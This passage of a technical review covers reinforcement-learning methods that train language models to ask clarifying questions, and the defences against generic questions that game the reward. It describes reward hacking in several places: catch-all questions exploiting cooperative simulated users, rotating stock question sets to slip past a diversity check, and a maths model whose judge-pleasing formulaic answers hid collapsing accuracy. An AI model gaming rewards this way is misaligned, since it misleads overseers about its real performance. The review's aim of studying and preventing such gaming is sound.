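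Checklist questions are another gap. If one question matches several entries, the user releases all of them in a single reply, so "What are your goal, budget, location and deadline?" could do well on many queries even if the model understands none of those queries.

These defences also depend on the simulated user following its rules. Zhang and colleagues had two people read 50 replies and mark which details each one disclosed, and the automatic scorer agreed well with them. This validates the scorer's count of disclosed details, but it doesn't show how often the simulated user disclosed more than the question warranted.

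### Rewarding what the answer reveals

Deng and colleagues' reward measures how much an exchange helps the model to predict the user's goal. Let x be the conversation so far, Q the question, A the answer and G\* the user's true goal, written out as text. Before adjusting for length, the reward is

R = log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x).

The model in training supplies both probabilities. The training program feeds it the true goal one token at a time and records the probability the model assigns to each one, so the model doesn't write out a guess at the goal. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long goals from counting for more than short ones.

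Bayes' theorem gives another way to read the reward. It expands the first probability into

P(G\* | x, Q, A) = P(A | G\*, Q, x) · P(G\* | x, Q) / P(A | Q, x).

Asking a question doesn't change what the user wants, so P(G\* | x, Q) equals P(G\* | x). This term cancels when we subtract log P(G\* | x), which leaves

R = log [P(A | G\*, Q, x) / P(A | Q, x)].

An answer therefore earns a high reward if it is much more likely to come from a user with this particular goal than from users in general.

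The sneaker exchange described earlier illustrates the calculation. Before any question, the tokens in the written goal have an average log-probability of −3.265. If the customer confirms the exchange, the average falls to −3.319, so the reward is −0.05. If the customer gives the gift card number instead, the average rises to −2.615, so the reward is 0.65. Since e^0.65 is about 1.9, the gift card number makes the goal's tokens nearly twice as probable on (geometric) average, while the confirmation makes them about 5% less probable.

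Deng and colleagues explain that the reward can be negative because useless exchanges distract the model and make the goal harder to predict. This distraction is helpful because it gives the model a reason not to ask. If the model's probabilities obeyed Bayes' theorem and users answered as the model expected, the average reward for any question would be a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is never negative. Asking would then never be worse on average than staying silent, which earns 0. Deng and colleagues' trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, compared with 4.2 before training.

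### Why this reward didn't stop vague questions

The second form of the reward explains why "Anything else?" gets as high a reward as a question about payment when the user is cooperative. Suppose the user still has four details to reveal, including a gift card number that someone who doesn't know the goal would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing.

If the model asks how the customer wants to pay, the customer is certain to give the gift card number. The reward is the logarithm of 1 divided by one in a million, which is about 13.8. If the model asks "Anything else?", the customer picks one of the four details at random, so there's a 1/4 chance of getting the gift card number. Users in general would also choose to talk about payment a quarter of the time, so the same 1/4 appears in the denominator and cancels, and the reward is again about 13.8.

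The example leaves out the risk that a specific question will ask about the wrong thing, and that risk makes the vague question even more attractive. The strict user answers "No, that's all" to "Anything else?" whatever the goal is, so the ratio is 1 and the reward is 0.

Kong and colleagues designed a related reward that doesn't require the true goal. It compares the probability of the agent's next action given the user's reply with its probability if the reply had been "No information found". They combine this with a reward for completing the task, and give the information reward more weight when the attempts in a group have similar outcomes. The reward has the same weakness, because a gift card number the user volunteered would change the agent's next action as much as one the agent had asked for.

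### How well did information gain work?

Deng and colleagues tested their questioner, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, acted as the customer-service agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent completed, averaged over three runs.

| Questioner | Retail | Airline | Average | Questions per task |
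|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5 | 13.3 | 14.9 | 4.2 |
| Trained on a judge's scores | 18.3 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 2.9 |
| Trained on log P(G\* \| x, Q, A) alone | 15.6 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| Trained on information gain | 18.3 | 17.3 | 17.8 | 1.3 |
| None, but the user states the full goal at the start | 20 | 16 | 18 | 0 |

The information-gain questioner has the best average, but the averages give the two kinds of task equal weight even though there were more than twice as many retail tasks as tasks of the other kind. Across all 165 tasks, the agent completed about 30 with the information-gain questioner, 26 with no questioner and 25 with the judge-trained one. It completed only about 31 when the user stated the full goal at the start, so even perfect questions might have added only about five tasks to the 26 completed without a questioner. This small range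 makes it hard to tell good questioners apart.

The fourth row gives another reason for doubt. The training method, a variant of GRPO, also subtracts the group's mean reward. All the questions in a group follow the same conversation, so log P(G\* | x) is the same for each, and leaving it out shifts every reward by the same amount without changing the advantages. The two versions should therefore have trained almost identically, unless the program handled outputs without a question differently. Yet their averages differ by 5 points. If that handling doesn't explain the difference, results must vary by several points between training runs, and the 4.6-point gap between information gain and the judge could also be due to chance.

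The tests with other agents are more convincing. Deng and colleagues paired the same questioner with five agents, and it raised every agent's success rate on both retail and airline tasks, lifting the overall average from 23.6% to 27.3%. A larger untrained questioner raised the average of only one of the five. The ten comparisons aren't independent, since they share the same questioner and tasks, but a consistent gain is less likely to be due to chance than a single one. Training two other small models in the same way also improved their results, by 2.4 and 3.7 points.

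These experiments support the claim that the strict user and the information-gain reward together produced a useful questioner that asked fewer questions. None of them isolates the effect of the strict user or measures how vague the questions were.

### Capping the credit for one question

Zhang and colleagues' training method, DialogGRPO, also rewards recovered information, but it maps out possible conversations before training begins. At each point in a conversation, a strong language model proposes several questions, and the VagueBench user answers them. A question that recovers something new leads to a further point, where the process repeats. The reward for a question that recovers n new pieces of information is

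R = V + α · min(n, c).

V estimates how well the conversation will turn out from there. It is the average quality of the final answers that the mapped conversations reach, minus a small penalty for each turn. The second term immediately rewards the information recovered, up to c pieces. A question that recovers nothing gets the average V at that point minus the penalty for one turn.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the cap so that one very productive question wouldn't dominate the comparison. It also reduces the reward for checklists. If the cap, c, were 2 (the paper gives no value), a checklist that recovered four details would get the same immediate credit as a question that recovered two. But the cap doesn't apply to V, and the checklist still gets a higher V because it shortens the conversation. The cap also doesn't affect a vague question that brings out one detail at a time, which is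 how "Anything else?" worked for Deng and colleagues' model. DialogGRPO relies on the simulated user to stop that.

The way DialogGRPO obtains its candidate questions may do more than the cap to prevent generic ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own questions and can find a catch-all by chance. In DialogGRPO, the strong model writes the candidates with access to the hidden information, which should make it less likely to propose vague ones. The policy, which never sees that information, learns by imitating the candidates, each weighted by e^(A/β), where A is its advantage and β is a constant. With β = 1, a question with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

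Because the program never scores the policy's own questions, no reward penalizes a bad habit the policy develops during training. If a stock question such as "What kind of help do you want?" is among the candidates and works, the policy learns it like any other.

The table shows the results on the vaguest queries. Answer quality is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the final answer omits something the user wanted or adds unsupported assumptions.

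| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked | Recovered per turn | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.0% | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Instructed to ask | 47.2% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Fine-tuned on the best mapped conversations | 85.6% | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 0.87 | 0.67 |

Most of the improvement came with imitating the best conversations. Comparing good and bad questions added less. When Zhang and colleagues removed the immediate credit, recovery fell only from 0.87 to 0.85 on these queries, and from 0.76 to 0.68 on those that obscured only the goal. They didn't test the reward without the cap.

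A smaller model trained with the same method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asked a question on 82.0% of the vaguest queries, not far below the larger model, but recovered only 0.43 pieces of information per turn. It evidently learned when to ask much better than it learned what to ask.

The published conversations contain both specific and generic questions. When a user wrote "Short-term stocks for next Monday", the trained model first asked whether they wanted recommendations or technical analysis of a particular sector or stock. It later asked whether they were an individual retail investor, a question that would fit almost any query about investing.

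### Rewarding specificity itself

A more direct approach is to score how specific a question is, regardless of the user's answer. Qi and colleagues did this in 2020 by training a classifier to recognize the question that a person had actually asked next in a conversation. The wrong options were random questions from elsewhere in the same conversation and questions that appeared more than once in the training data, so the classifier learned to give low scores to common questions and to questions asked at the wrong moment. The specificity reward was the classifier's estimate of the probability that a question was the real next one.

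They gave this reward and the informativeness reward equal weight. On their test conversations, human-written questions scored an average of 0.635 for informativeness and 0.821 for specificity, for a combined reward of about 0.73. If "What else?" got a perfect informativeness score, it would earn less than this average only if the classifier scored its specificity below about 0.46. The defence therefore depends heavily on the classifier, which was fairly accurate but far from perfect, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of about 75%.

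Training raised the average specificity score, a proxy for how specific the questions were, from 0.779 to 0.835. This was slightly above the score for human-written questions, even though the two doctoral students mostly found the human-written ones more specific.

The paper's examples suggest some reasons. The classifier gave clearly different scores to "What was the first album released?" and "What was her first recording?", which ask for nearly the same thing. It also failed to penalize a question that had probably just been answered. Another limitation is that the list of common questions came from human conversations, so it would not include a new stock phrase that a model invented during training, however often the model used it. CLARITI's diversity check avoids this by comparing questions with the model's own recent output.

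### Variety within a request and across requests

*Diverse and Specific Clarification Question Generation with Keywords* tried to make questions specific by having the model choose their subject first. Its system, KPCNet, writes questions that a shopper might ask about an Amazon product description. One part predicts keywords, such as "cooker" and "rice", and another turns them into a question, such as "Can you cook rice in this cooker?" The system learned from shoppers' recorded questions, without any reward.

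Human raters scored the specificity of KPCNet's questions at 1.81 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.45 for those of a standard model that wrote questions directly and 2.68 for those of real shoppers. However, more of KPCNet's questions were illogical than the standard model's. The paper gives "does the lid have a lid?" as an example.

The paper distinguishes local diversity, the variety among the questions about one product, from global diversity, the variety among all the questions a system writes. Only global diversity can reveal that a model asks the same thing about every product.

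In human ratings, local diversity by itself reduced redundancy but barely changed the number of useful questions. When each system wrote three questions per product, the standard model averaged 0.59 redundant questions and 1.55 useful ones per set. A system designed for variety averaged 0.13 redundant questions and 1.53 useful ones. The version of KPCNet that grouped related keywords did somewhat better, with 1.76 useful questions, while shoppers' own sets averaged 2.68.

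Its questions about a pair of blue-grey dining chairs show the difference between the two kinds of variety. It asked about the chair's color, the seat's dimensions and the weight limit. These questions differ from one another, but they would suit almost any chair, and the product's title already gave the color.

In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) built a set of about 10,000 training examples without human labels, using a rule to keep the questions for each query diverse. For each query that needed clarification, a language model proposed three questions and labelled the kind of missing information each one asked about. Its instructions barred it from asking about the same kind twice. If the first question about a request for coffee shops concerned the location, the second had to ask about something else, such as the price.

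Of the three questions, the one that most reduced disagreement among five language models became the training example. The models had already answered the original query, and a program had grouped their answers by meaning. For each candidate question, a simulated user supplied an answer and the models tried the query again. The question's gain was the drop in the entropy of the split between groups. If the first answers split two, two and one, the entropy was about 1.05 (using natural logarithms). If four models then agreed, it fell to 0.50, a gain of 0.55. If they split three to two, it fell to 0.67, a gain of only 0.38.

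The ban on reuse applies only to the three candidates for one query, so "What is your budget?" can still win for coffee shops, gifts and laptops. Choosing by entropy doesn't prevent this either, and it has the same weakness as Deng and colleagues' reward. If the simulated user volunteers a useful detail in reply to a vague question, the five models will agree more and the vague question will get the credit.

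The selection step did improve the questions by another measure. Yang and colleagues used a language model to check whether each question asked about the kind of information that a reference answer called for. When the training data used the entropy-based choice, the share of questions that passed rose from 43% to 55%, from 51% to 72% and from 45% to 62% on their three test sets. They then added a stage of GRPO, which rewarded the model for outputs that agreed with the constructed examples. The share rose by another one or two points on two test sets but fell from 72% to 63% on the other. They don't report an experiment without the ban on reuse, or how often the model asked the same question about different queries.

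### Removing vague examples before training

Developers can also remove vague questions from the data that a model imitates. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to ask good questions about research papers, as a peer reviewer does. These questions often probe a paper's argument instead of asking for missing facts, but they can also be generic.

They started with about 151,000 questions from reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and filtered them in four stages:

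1. Removing questions shorter than 100 characters left 117,000.
2. Removing questions that repeated others in different words left 95,000.
3. Removing comments on typing errors, formatting and other non-technical matters left 54,000.
4. Removing vague, speculative or unsupported questions left about 15,500.

In the last stage, a language model discarded 71% of the questions that reached it. The rules it applied reject "Can you elaborate on the methodology?" and general questions about limitations or future work. They also reject requests for results that the paper doesn't report, such as a different measure of accuracy. Rejecting these requests is questionable if the goal is to train a model to ask for missing information, because they may be entirely specific.

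Fine-tuning on the filtered questions hardly helped. A 7-billion-parameter model picked up the reviewers' phrasing but not the substance of their questions. Sharma and colleagues scored questions on three criteria, each worth up to 1 point: whether answering takes real thought, whether the question cites evidence from the paper, and whether it is specific to that paper. A question that could apply to almost any paper, such as "What if we increase the depth of the neural network?", fails the third. An automatic scorer they had trained on human ratings gave the model an average of 0.02 out of 3 before fine-tuning and 0.03 after.

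They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, using the scorer as the reward, and its average score rose to 0.17. That is still very low, and it was measured by the same scorer used in training. The evidence for their larger 32-billion-parameter model is better. The automatic scorer gave it 0.55, compared with 0.28 for the model it started from. Human raters, who didn't know each question's source, gave it 0.66, so it doesn't seem to have raised its score merely by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. Reviewers' own questions got 1.57. On the criterion that penalizes generic questions, the model scored 0.26 and the reviewers 0.57.

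These results show that filtered examples weren't enough, but the filter may still have helped. Sharma and colleagues don't report fine-tuning a model on the unfiltered questions, and such a model might have done even worse.

Filtering the data once has an advantage over filtering a model's output throughout training, because the model gets no reward for passing a data filter and so isn't trained to get around it. But the filter controls only what the model imitates. Each specific question appears once, while common phrasings recur across thousands of examples, so a model can learn the phrasings well without learning much of the reasoning behind the questions. Cleaner data should also make the model ask fewer vague questions at the start of reinforcement learning, which slows their spread but doesn't stop it if the reward favors them.

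An output filter such as CLARITI's can catch a template that appears only after reinforcement learning has begun, even if the template was never in the training data. But the model is rewarded for whatever gets past the filter, so training can teach it to exploit the filter's mistakes. The two methods can work together, and CLARITI's developers used both.

The table compares the defences by the questions that each one should block and those that it lets through.

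| Defence | Blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Strict simulated user | "Anything else?" and similar catch-alls | Stock questions about one subject, such as payment |
| User who releases only matching details | Catch-alls and repeated questions | "What do you want?" and checklists |
| Information-gain reward | Confirmations of what the user has already said | Vague questions, if the user volunteers details |
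| Cap on credit per question | Part of the extra reward for checklists | Vague questions that recover one detail at a time |
| Candidates written in advance (DialogGRPO) | Catch-alls that the policy might discover by itself | Stock candidates that work, and habits that the policy develops later |
| Specificity classifier | Questions that people often ask | New stock phrases |
| Keywords chosen first (KPCNet) | Questions with no particular subject | Stock subjects, such as size and color |
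| Ban on reusing a subject (CLAIM) | Repetition within one request | The same question for every request |
| Filtered training data (IntelliAsk) | Vague examples that a model could imitate | Vague questions that later rewards favor |

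## When is a generic question the right one to ask?

People who gather information for a living often ask generic questions, which the defences described so far treat as a fault. Doctors ask patients whether there is something else they want to discuss, and many software projects ask everyone who reports a bug for the error message and the version. A penalty on generic questions would apply to these too. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the answers help.

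### What a question is worth

Decision theory measures this with the value of information: the expected outcome after hearing the answer, minus the expected outcome of acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language models. Let θ be what the user really wants, b(θ) the probability that the assistant gives to each possibility, and U(θ, a) how well action a would serve a user who wants θ. Acting now is worth

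V(b) = max_a Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a),

the expected result of the best available action. If the assistant first asks question q and hears answer y, its beliefs change to b_y and it may choose a different action. On average, the result is then worth

V_post(b, q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y).

A question q is worth asking if its value of information, V_post(b, q) − V(b), exceeds c, the burden it puts on the user. This test does not depend on how many other requests the question would fit.

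Suppose a coding agent repairs a bug 20% of the time from an incomplete report, and 60% of the time once it has the one missing detail. A repair earns 1 point, and asking a question subtracts 0.05. An open question ("Is there something about the failure you haven't mentioned?") gets the detail from the user half the time. In the first case below, the agent has no idea which of ten details is missing. In the second, the user mentions an error message without quoting it, so the agent is 90% sure that the message is the missing detail.

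| Case | Question | Chance of getting the detail | Value of information | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equally likely gaps | Specific | 10% | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Ten equally likely gaps | Open | 50% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Message probably missing | Specific | 90% | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Message probably missing | Open | 50% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The open question is worth more in the first case, and the specific question is worth more in the second. Higher stakes wouldn't change these rankings, but they would make more questions worth asking. If a repair were worth 10, even the specific question in the first case would have a net value of 0.35.

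Open questions may also take more effort to answer, because the user has to work out what is relevant and write it down. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, therefore count the effort of writing the answer separately from the effort of reading the question. If the combined effort for the open question were 0.25, the agent in the first case would do best to ask nothing.

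The comparison has the same form as the earlier one between p and g, the chances that a specific and a vague question, respectively, bring out a missing detail. But in the earlier comparison, g described a simulated user and the payoff was a training reward. If real people volunteer the missing detail as readily as the simulated user does, a model that asks "Anything else?" is asking a good question rather than exploiting its reward.

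We can learn little about open questions from existing methods based on the value of information. Dong and colleagues allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, because otherwise the sum over possible answers would be intractable. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions, but it could not choose an open question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues sample free-text answers from a simulated user, so their method could estimate the value of an open question, but the estimate would depend on how much information the simulated user volunteers.

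They also consider cases where the user can correct the assistant's first attempt. When corrections took little effort, asking first often had no benefit under their method. Showing someone a draft works much like asking an open question, because they can object to anything wrong with it, and the draft also gives them something concrete to react to.

Deng and colleagues rewarded questions for information gain, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that a question can have a high information gain without helping with the task. For instance, a long order number is very hard to guess, so learning it produces a large gain even if the agent could have looked it up.

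### Good questions that suit many bug reports

CLARITI's answerability score and diversity check conflict, because many answerable questions would fit nearly any bug report. Vijayvargiya and colleagues analyzed the answerability of the non-redundant questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano asked about 500 shortened reports. They sorted the 60 features that distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions into four kinds of advice. The table gives the median effect size for each kind, where effect size is the difference between the two groups' scores for a feature.

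| Advice | Answerable example | Unanswerable example | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground the question in evidence | Share the stack trace | What is the middleware execution order? | 0.111 |
| Ensure the user can act on it | Run the tests and share the output | What would happen if you refactored? | 0.093 |
| Demand a precise value | Which Python version? | What is the optimal version? | 0.081 |
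| Minimize the scope | Provide a 10-line script demonstrating this | Describe your entire architecture | 0.072 |

(A stack trace lists the function calls that were running when a program failed.)

The effects are modest, at most 0.191, and the 60 features overlap. For example, a request for a minimal reproducible example appears three times among the top 20 for the two models combined. Nine of the 60 lack a significance mark in the appendix, although the main text gives p < 0.05 for all of them. Still, the general pattern is plausible.

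Most of a model's requests for error messages could risk the penalty even if every one were justified. Among 112 real reports that experts had judged badly underspecified, either 33% or 65% lacked error information (the paper's two figures conflict). Suppose a model asks for the error message exactly when it is missing, and the judge compares each set of questions with two sets about other reports. A request risks the penalty if at least one of those two sets also contains it. The chance of that is 55% with the lower figure and 88% with the higher one.

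Version details were missing from only 3% of those reports, so the same calculation gives 6%. A model that keeps asking for versions is therefore much more likely to be using a template than one that keeps asking for error messages. The check treats the two alike. (The training reports were shortened artificially, so their gaps may be distributed differently.)

A model can also repeat a question and still use the report to decide when to ask it. If it asks for the error message whenever the report lacks it, and otherwise asks nothing, the mutual information I(X;Q) is about 0.9 bits with either figure, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a choice between two options. If it asks every time, I(X;Q) is 0. A fairer penalty would compare how often the model asks for something the report lacks with how often it asks for something the report already includes.

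### Tying a stock request to the report

Vijayvargiya and colleagues would probably reply that a model can ask for a stack trace without using a template, by tying the request to details in the bug report. Instead of asking for "the full error message", for example, it could ask what the log prints after the new middleware loads.

Their analysis gives this reply some support. Questions that refer to specific function calls the user probably made were also more common among the answerable ones. The effect size was 0.108, close to the 0.116 for requesting a minimal reproducible example, so a question can be both specific to the user's report and easy to answer.

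Naming a component helps if it tells the user which evidence to send, for instance when the log contains several errors. It adds nothing if there is only one error message, and it can do harm if the model guesses the wrong component. Suppose a plain request gets the error message 90% of the time, but the fault lies outside the middleware in 30% of cases, and users asked only about the middleware then report no error. The narrower question succeeds 63% of the time, and with the earlier numbers the value of asking falls from 0.36 to 0.25. A model trained to avoid similar questions would still have a reason to ask the narrower one.

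### Questions that users can't answer

Pushing for specificity can produce questions that users can't answer. The answer to "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" might reveal the cause of a bug, but few people who report bugs could find it out. Suppose the answer would raise the agent's success rate from 20% to 80%, but only 5% of users could give it. Asking then raises the expected success rate by only 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 penalty for asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues give "What URL appears in the error message?" as an example of a question about a less important kind of information that a user can answer by looking at the screen.

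They also found that as models asked more questions, a smaller share were answerable and the agent's success rate levelled off. They didn't experimentally vary the number of questions, so the models might have asked more questions about harder reports.

A question can be unanswerable without being too specific. "Describe your entire architecture" asks for too much, and "What is the optimal version?" may have no definite answer. The labelling can also be too harsh on requests for new evidence. A request for test output counts as unanswerable if the complete report doesn't contain that output, even when the user could run the tests and share it within minutes.

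### How people rate questions in web search

In *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) concluded that specific clarifying questions are more useful than generic ones. They analyzed human ratings of clarifying questions from Microsoft's Bing search engine, 575 in one dataset and 1,034 in another.

But some of the best-rated questions were open-ended ones that included the user's query. Raters judged "What would you like to know about [query]?" good 94% of the time in the first dataset and 75% in the second. "Who are you shopping for?" is more specific, but was rated good only 57% of the time. "What are you trying to do?" doesn't mention the query. It was never rated good in the first dataset and always rated good in the second, which suggests that some templates had very few ratings.

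The search engine also showed suggested answers with each question. In the second dataset, the share of good ratings rose from 65% with two suggestions to 85% with five. The suggestions could be specific even when the question was a template, so users could see what kind of answer would help. These ratings measure satisfaction with the question, not whether people found what they were looking for.

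### "Anything else?" and "something else?"

Medicine has better evidence on open questions because researchers can compare what patients planned to raise with what they discussed. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, but often raise only one in response to an opening like "What can I do for you today?"

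Heritage, Robinson and colleagues (2007), in *Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, tested two follow-up questions with 20 American family physicians and 224 patients. Each physician first saw four patients as usual. The researchers then randomly assigned the physicians to ask later patients either "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" or the same question with "something" in place of "anything". Patients listed their concerns in a survey before the visit.

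Compared with the usual visits, the "something" question eliminated 78% of unmet concerns. The effect of the "anything" question was not statistically significant (p = 0.122). Neither question made visits longer. A summary of the trial, *Changing one word in a question from the doctor can dramatically reduce patients' unmet concerns in primary care*, reports that among patients with more than one concern, 90% said yes to "something" and 53% to "anything". One explanation is that English speakers tend to use "any" in negative sentences ("I don't have any pain"), so the word may prompt patients to say no.

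Both questions could be put to any patient, so a specificity score would rate them the same, even though one was far more useful. The comparison with bug reports is loose, because patients know what is worrying them, while someone reporting a bug may not know which technical detail matters. Open questions should therefore work better for finding out what people want than for collecting technical evidence.

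*Findings from a feasibility study to improve GP elicitation of patient concerns* (Leydon, Stuart and colleagues, 2018) found no such effect in Britain. The study recruited 21 general practitioners and 320 patients and compared "any other concerns", "some other concerns" and usual care. The number of concerns discussed was similar in all three groups. There was little room for improvement, because only 9 of 252 patients left without raising everything they had planned to (three in the usual-care group, four in the "some" group and two in the "any" group). With so few cases, the study couldn't have detected an effect like the American one.

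Patients raised further concerns without being asked in 51% of the recorded ordinary consultations, which may explain why so few concerns went unmet. An open question adds little if people will volunteer their concerns anyway. Leydon and colleagues suggest that the timing of the question may matter more than the wording, since doctors who asked about other concerns usually did so late in the consultation.

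### Do real users refuse vague questions?

Deng and colleagues trained with a strict simulated user that reveals nothing in response to a vague question. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) adopts the idea, training a model with a simulated user that reveals information only in response to precise, relevant questions. The American trial suggests that this is too strict for people who know they have more to say, since 53% of such patients said yes even to the less effective wording.

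A fully cooperative simulated user is unrealistic too. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users bring the same 165 τ-Bench tasks to the same customer-service agent. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of those from a user simulated by GPT-4o. The simulated users tended to give more details up front, such as a full name, an email address and an order number. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

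These results suggest that real users volunteer less than cooperative simulated ones, but they don't give a value for g because they measure whole conversations, not replies to vague questions. The participants were also playing customers from written instructions, which may have made it easier to say what they had left out.

Changing the simulated user's instructions can correct one behavior but distort others. Zhou and colleagues tested a prompt based on their findings on 50 tasks. It made some behaviors more realistic but lowered the overall realism score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Changing the instructions worked somewhat better in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), where simulated users used polite phrases in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for people. Telling the simulated users to be less polite brought the agent's success rates closer to its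 rates with people for some groups. Deng and colleagues' strict instructions could similarly make replies to vague questions more realistic and other replies less so.

Another approach is to train the simulated user on real messages. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one chat assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages people had written to chatbots. In a user study, 283 participants preferred the first assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance, and preferred the second to the untrained one 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, the second assistant did not do significantly better than the first on coding tasks, so the benefit may not extend to bug reports. Fine-tuned simulated users also did poorly in the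 customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, partly because they struggled to follow complex instructions.

No single level of strictness would represent all users. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) bases its simulated users on records of developers working with coding agents, and gives them types such as "Vague Requester" and "Expert Nitpicker". A similar mixture could be useful in training. If half the simulated users refused generic questions and the other half volunteered a useful detail 90% of the time, g would be 0.45. A model whose specific questions succeed 40% of the time would still do slightly better with a generic one, but specific questions would earn more reward once they succeeded over 45% of the time. With only cooperative users, they would have to succeed over 90% of the time.

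## Do the defences hold up under further training?

A defence against generic questions may work for a few hundred training steps and then fail. As training continues, the model becomes more likely to ask whatever earns reward, including questions that exploit a weakness nobody has noticed. Much of the evidence that these defences work comes from models tested early in training, so it doesn't show that the defences last.

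### What a test would need

Researchers could test this by training well after the reward levels off and examining the model's questions at regular intervals. They could also repeat the run with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under a strong penalty, a defence may seem to work only because the model hasn't changed much.

The final tests need a different simulated user and judge from those used in training, or preferably real people, because a model can learn the habits of a particular user or judge. The reward and the success rate don't show how generic the questions are, so the tests also need to measure this, for example by checking whether each question would fit other requests equally well.

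In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask people what they want in a picture before generating it. Their study meets some of these conditions, as do CLARITI and the questioner by Deng and colleagues.

| Study | Steps trained | Step tested | Penalty for moving away from the start | Who answered the questions in tests |
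|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues (CLARITI) | 200 | Not stated | Yes, with a weight of 0.05 | A simulated user |
| Deng and colleagues | 2,010 | 670 | Yes, as part of the reward | A more cooperative simulated user than in training |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | 283 and 300 (two versions) | 219 and 294 | None | Simulated users and real people |

None of the three measured directly whether the questions would fit other requests.

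### Reward curves that keep rising

CLARITI's average reward tripled over its 200 training steps. The information-gain reward in Deng and colleagues' main run rose from near zero to about 0.15 by step 200 and kept rising. They describe this trend as stable, with no sign of collapse.

A rising reward doesn't rule out generic questions, though, because generic questions can raise the reward. In Deng and colleagues' preliminary runs, the model that kept asking vague questions also earned high rewards. As further signs of stability, they report that the entropy of the model's output fell and then levelled off, and that each version of the policy differed only slightly from the one before. But a policy that settles on one stock question would also have steady entropy and small updates.

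During training, they saved a copy of the model every 670 steps, which gave three copies over 2,010 steps, and took their main results from the first without explaining why. Testing the two later copies on the same tasks and comparing the questions all three ask would be an easy way to find out whether further training made the model worse or its questions more generic. Neither they nor Vijayvargiya and colleagues report a deliberate test of this kind.

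In the final tests, a smaller model played the simulated user, so the questioner hadn't just learned the habits of one simulated user. But the smaller model had the cooperative instructions, and a cooperative user would be unlikely to expose a questioner that had drifted toward vague questions.

### Late collapse in mathematics

An experiment on school mathematics shows how badly a reward curve can mislead, though it is only an analogy because the model was solving problems, not asking for information. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model without using the correct answers. A judge read each solution followed by the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability that the judge gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, the model judged its own solutions.

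Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost the same as when the researchers rewarded answers that matched the answer key. When they kept training the model far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and mostly unrelated to the problems, and many contained empty assurances that the answer was right.

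A researcher who had stopped training at the plateau would have reported a success. The best-known tests of clarifying questions either end at around that stage or have no reported stopping point, so they can't rule out a similar decline.

Rentschler and Roberts averaged the verdicts of four judge models from different developers, hoping that the judges would have different weaknesses. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the model being trained found wrong solutions that most of the judges accepted. If this carries over to clarifying questions, adding more judges won't help much when they all tend to overlook the same template.

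Giving the judge a small number of correct answers worked much better. With answers to 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the extended training. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

For CLARITI, the nearest equivalent would be to let the coding agent attempt the repair for a small share of the question sets. Checking 1% of the sets in one pass through the training data would take 80 attempts, and checking 10% would take 800. This is far fewer attempts than rewarding every set by its repair would take, but the results would be much noisier than an answer key because the agent often fails even with the complete report.

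Judging questions by whether the bug gets fixed might not make them less generic. CLARITI's judge is already given the complete report when it scores answerability, but it has no comparable reference for deciding whether a question would fit other reports. A successful repair wouldn't provide one, since a stock request for the error message may well help to fix the bug. Having people mark which questions in a small sample are generic would address this more directly.

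### Rotating among stock questions

Further training could also expose the short memory of CLARITI's diversity check, which compares each new set of questions with only two earlier ones. Suppose that a policy ignores the report and picks at random among m stock sets, none of which resemble one another, and that the two earlier sets concern other reports. The chance that the new set matches neither of them is

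(1 − 1/m)².

The table is an illustrative calculation based on this formula, not a result from the CLARITI paper. It uses the earlier example in which a stock set earns 0.83 if the judge finds nothing similar. A rejected set earns either 0 or 0.25, because the paper describes rejection in two ways.

| Stock sets in rotation | Chance of matching neither earlier set | Average reward if rejected sets earn 0 | Average reward if they earn 0.25 |
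|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 44% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 81% | 0.67 | 0.72 |
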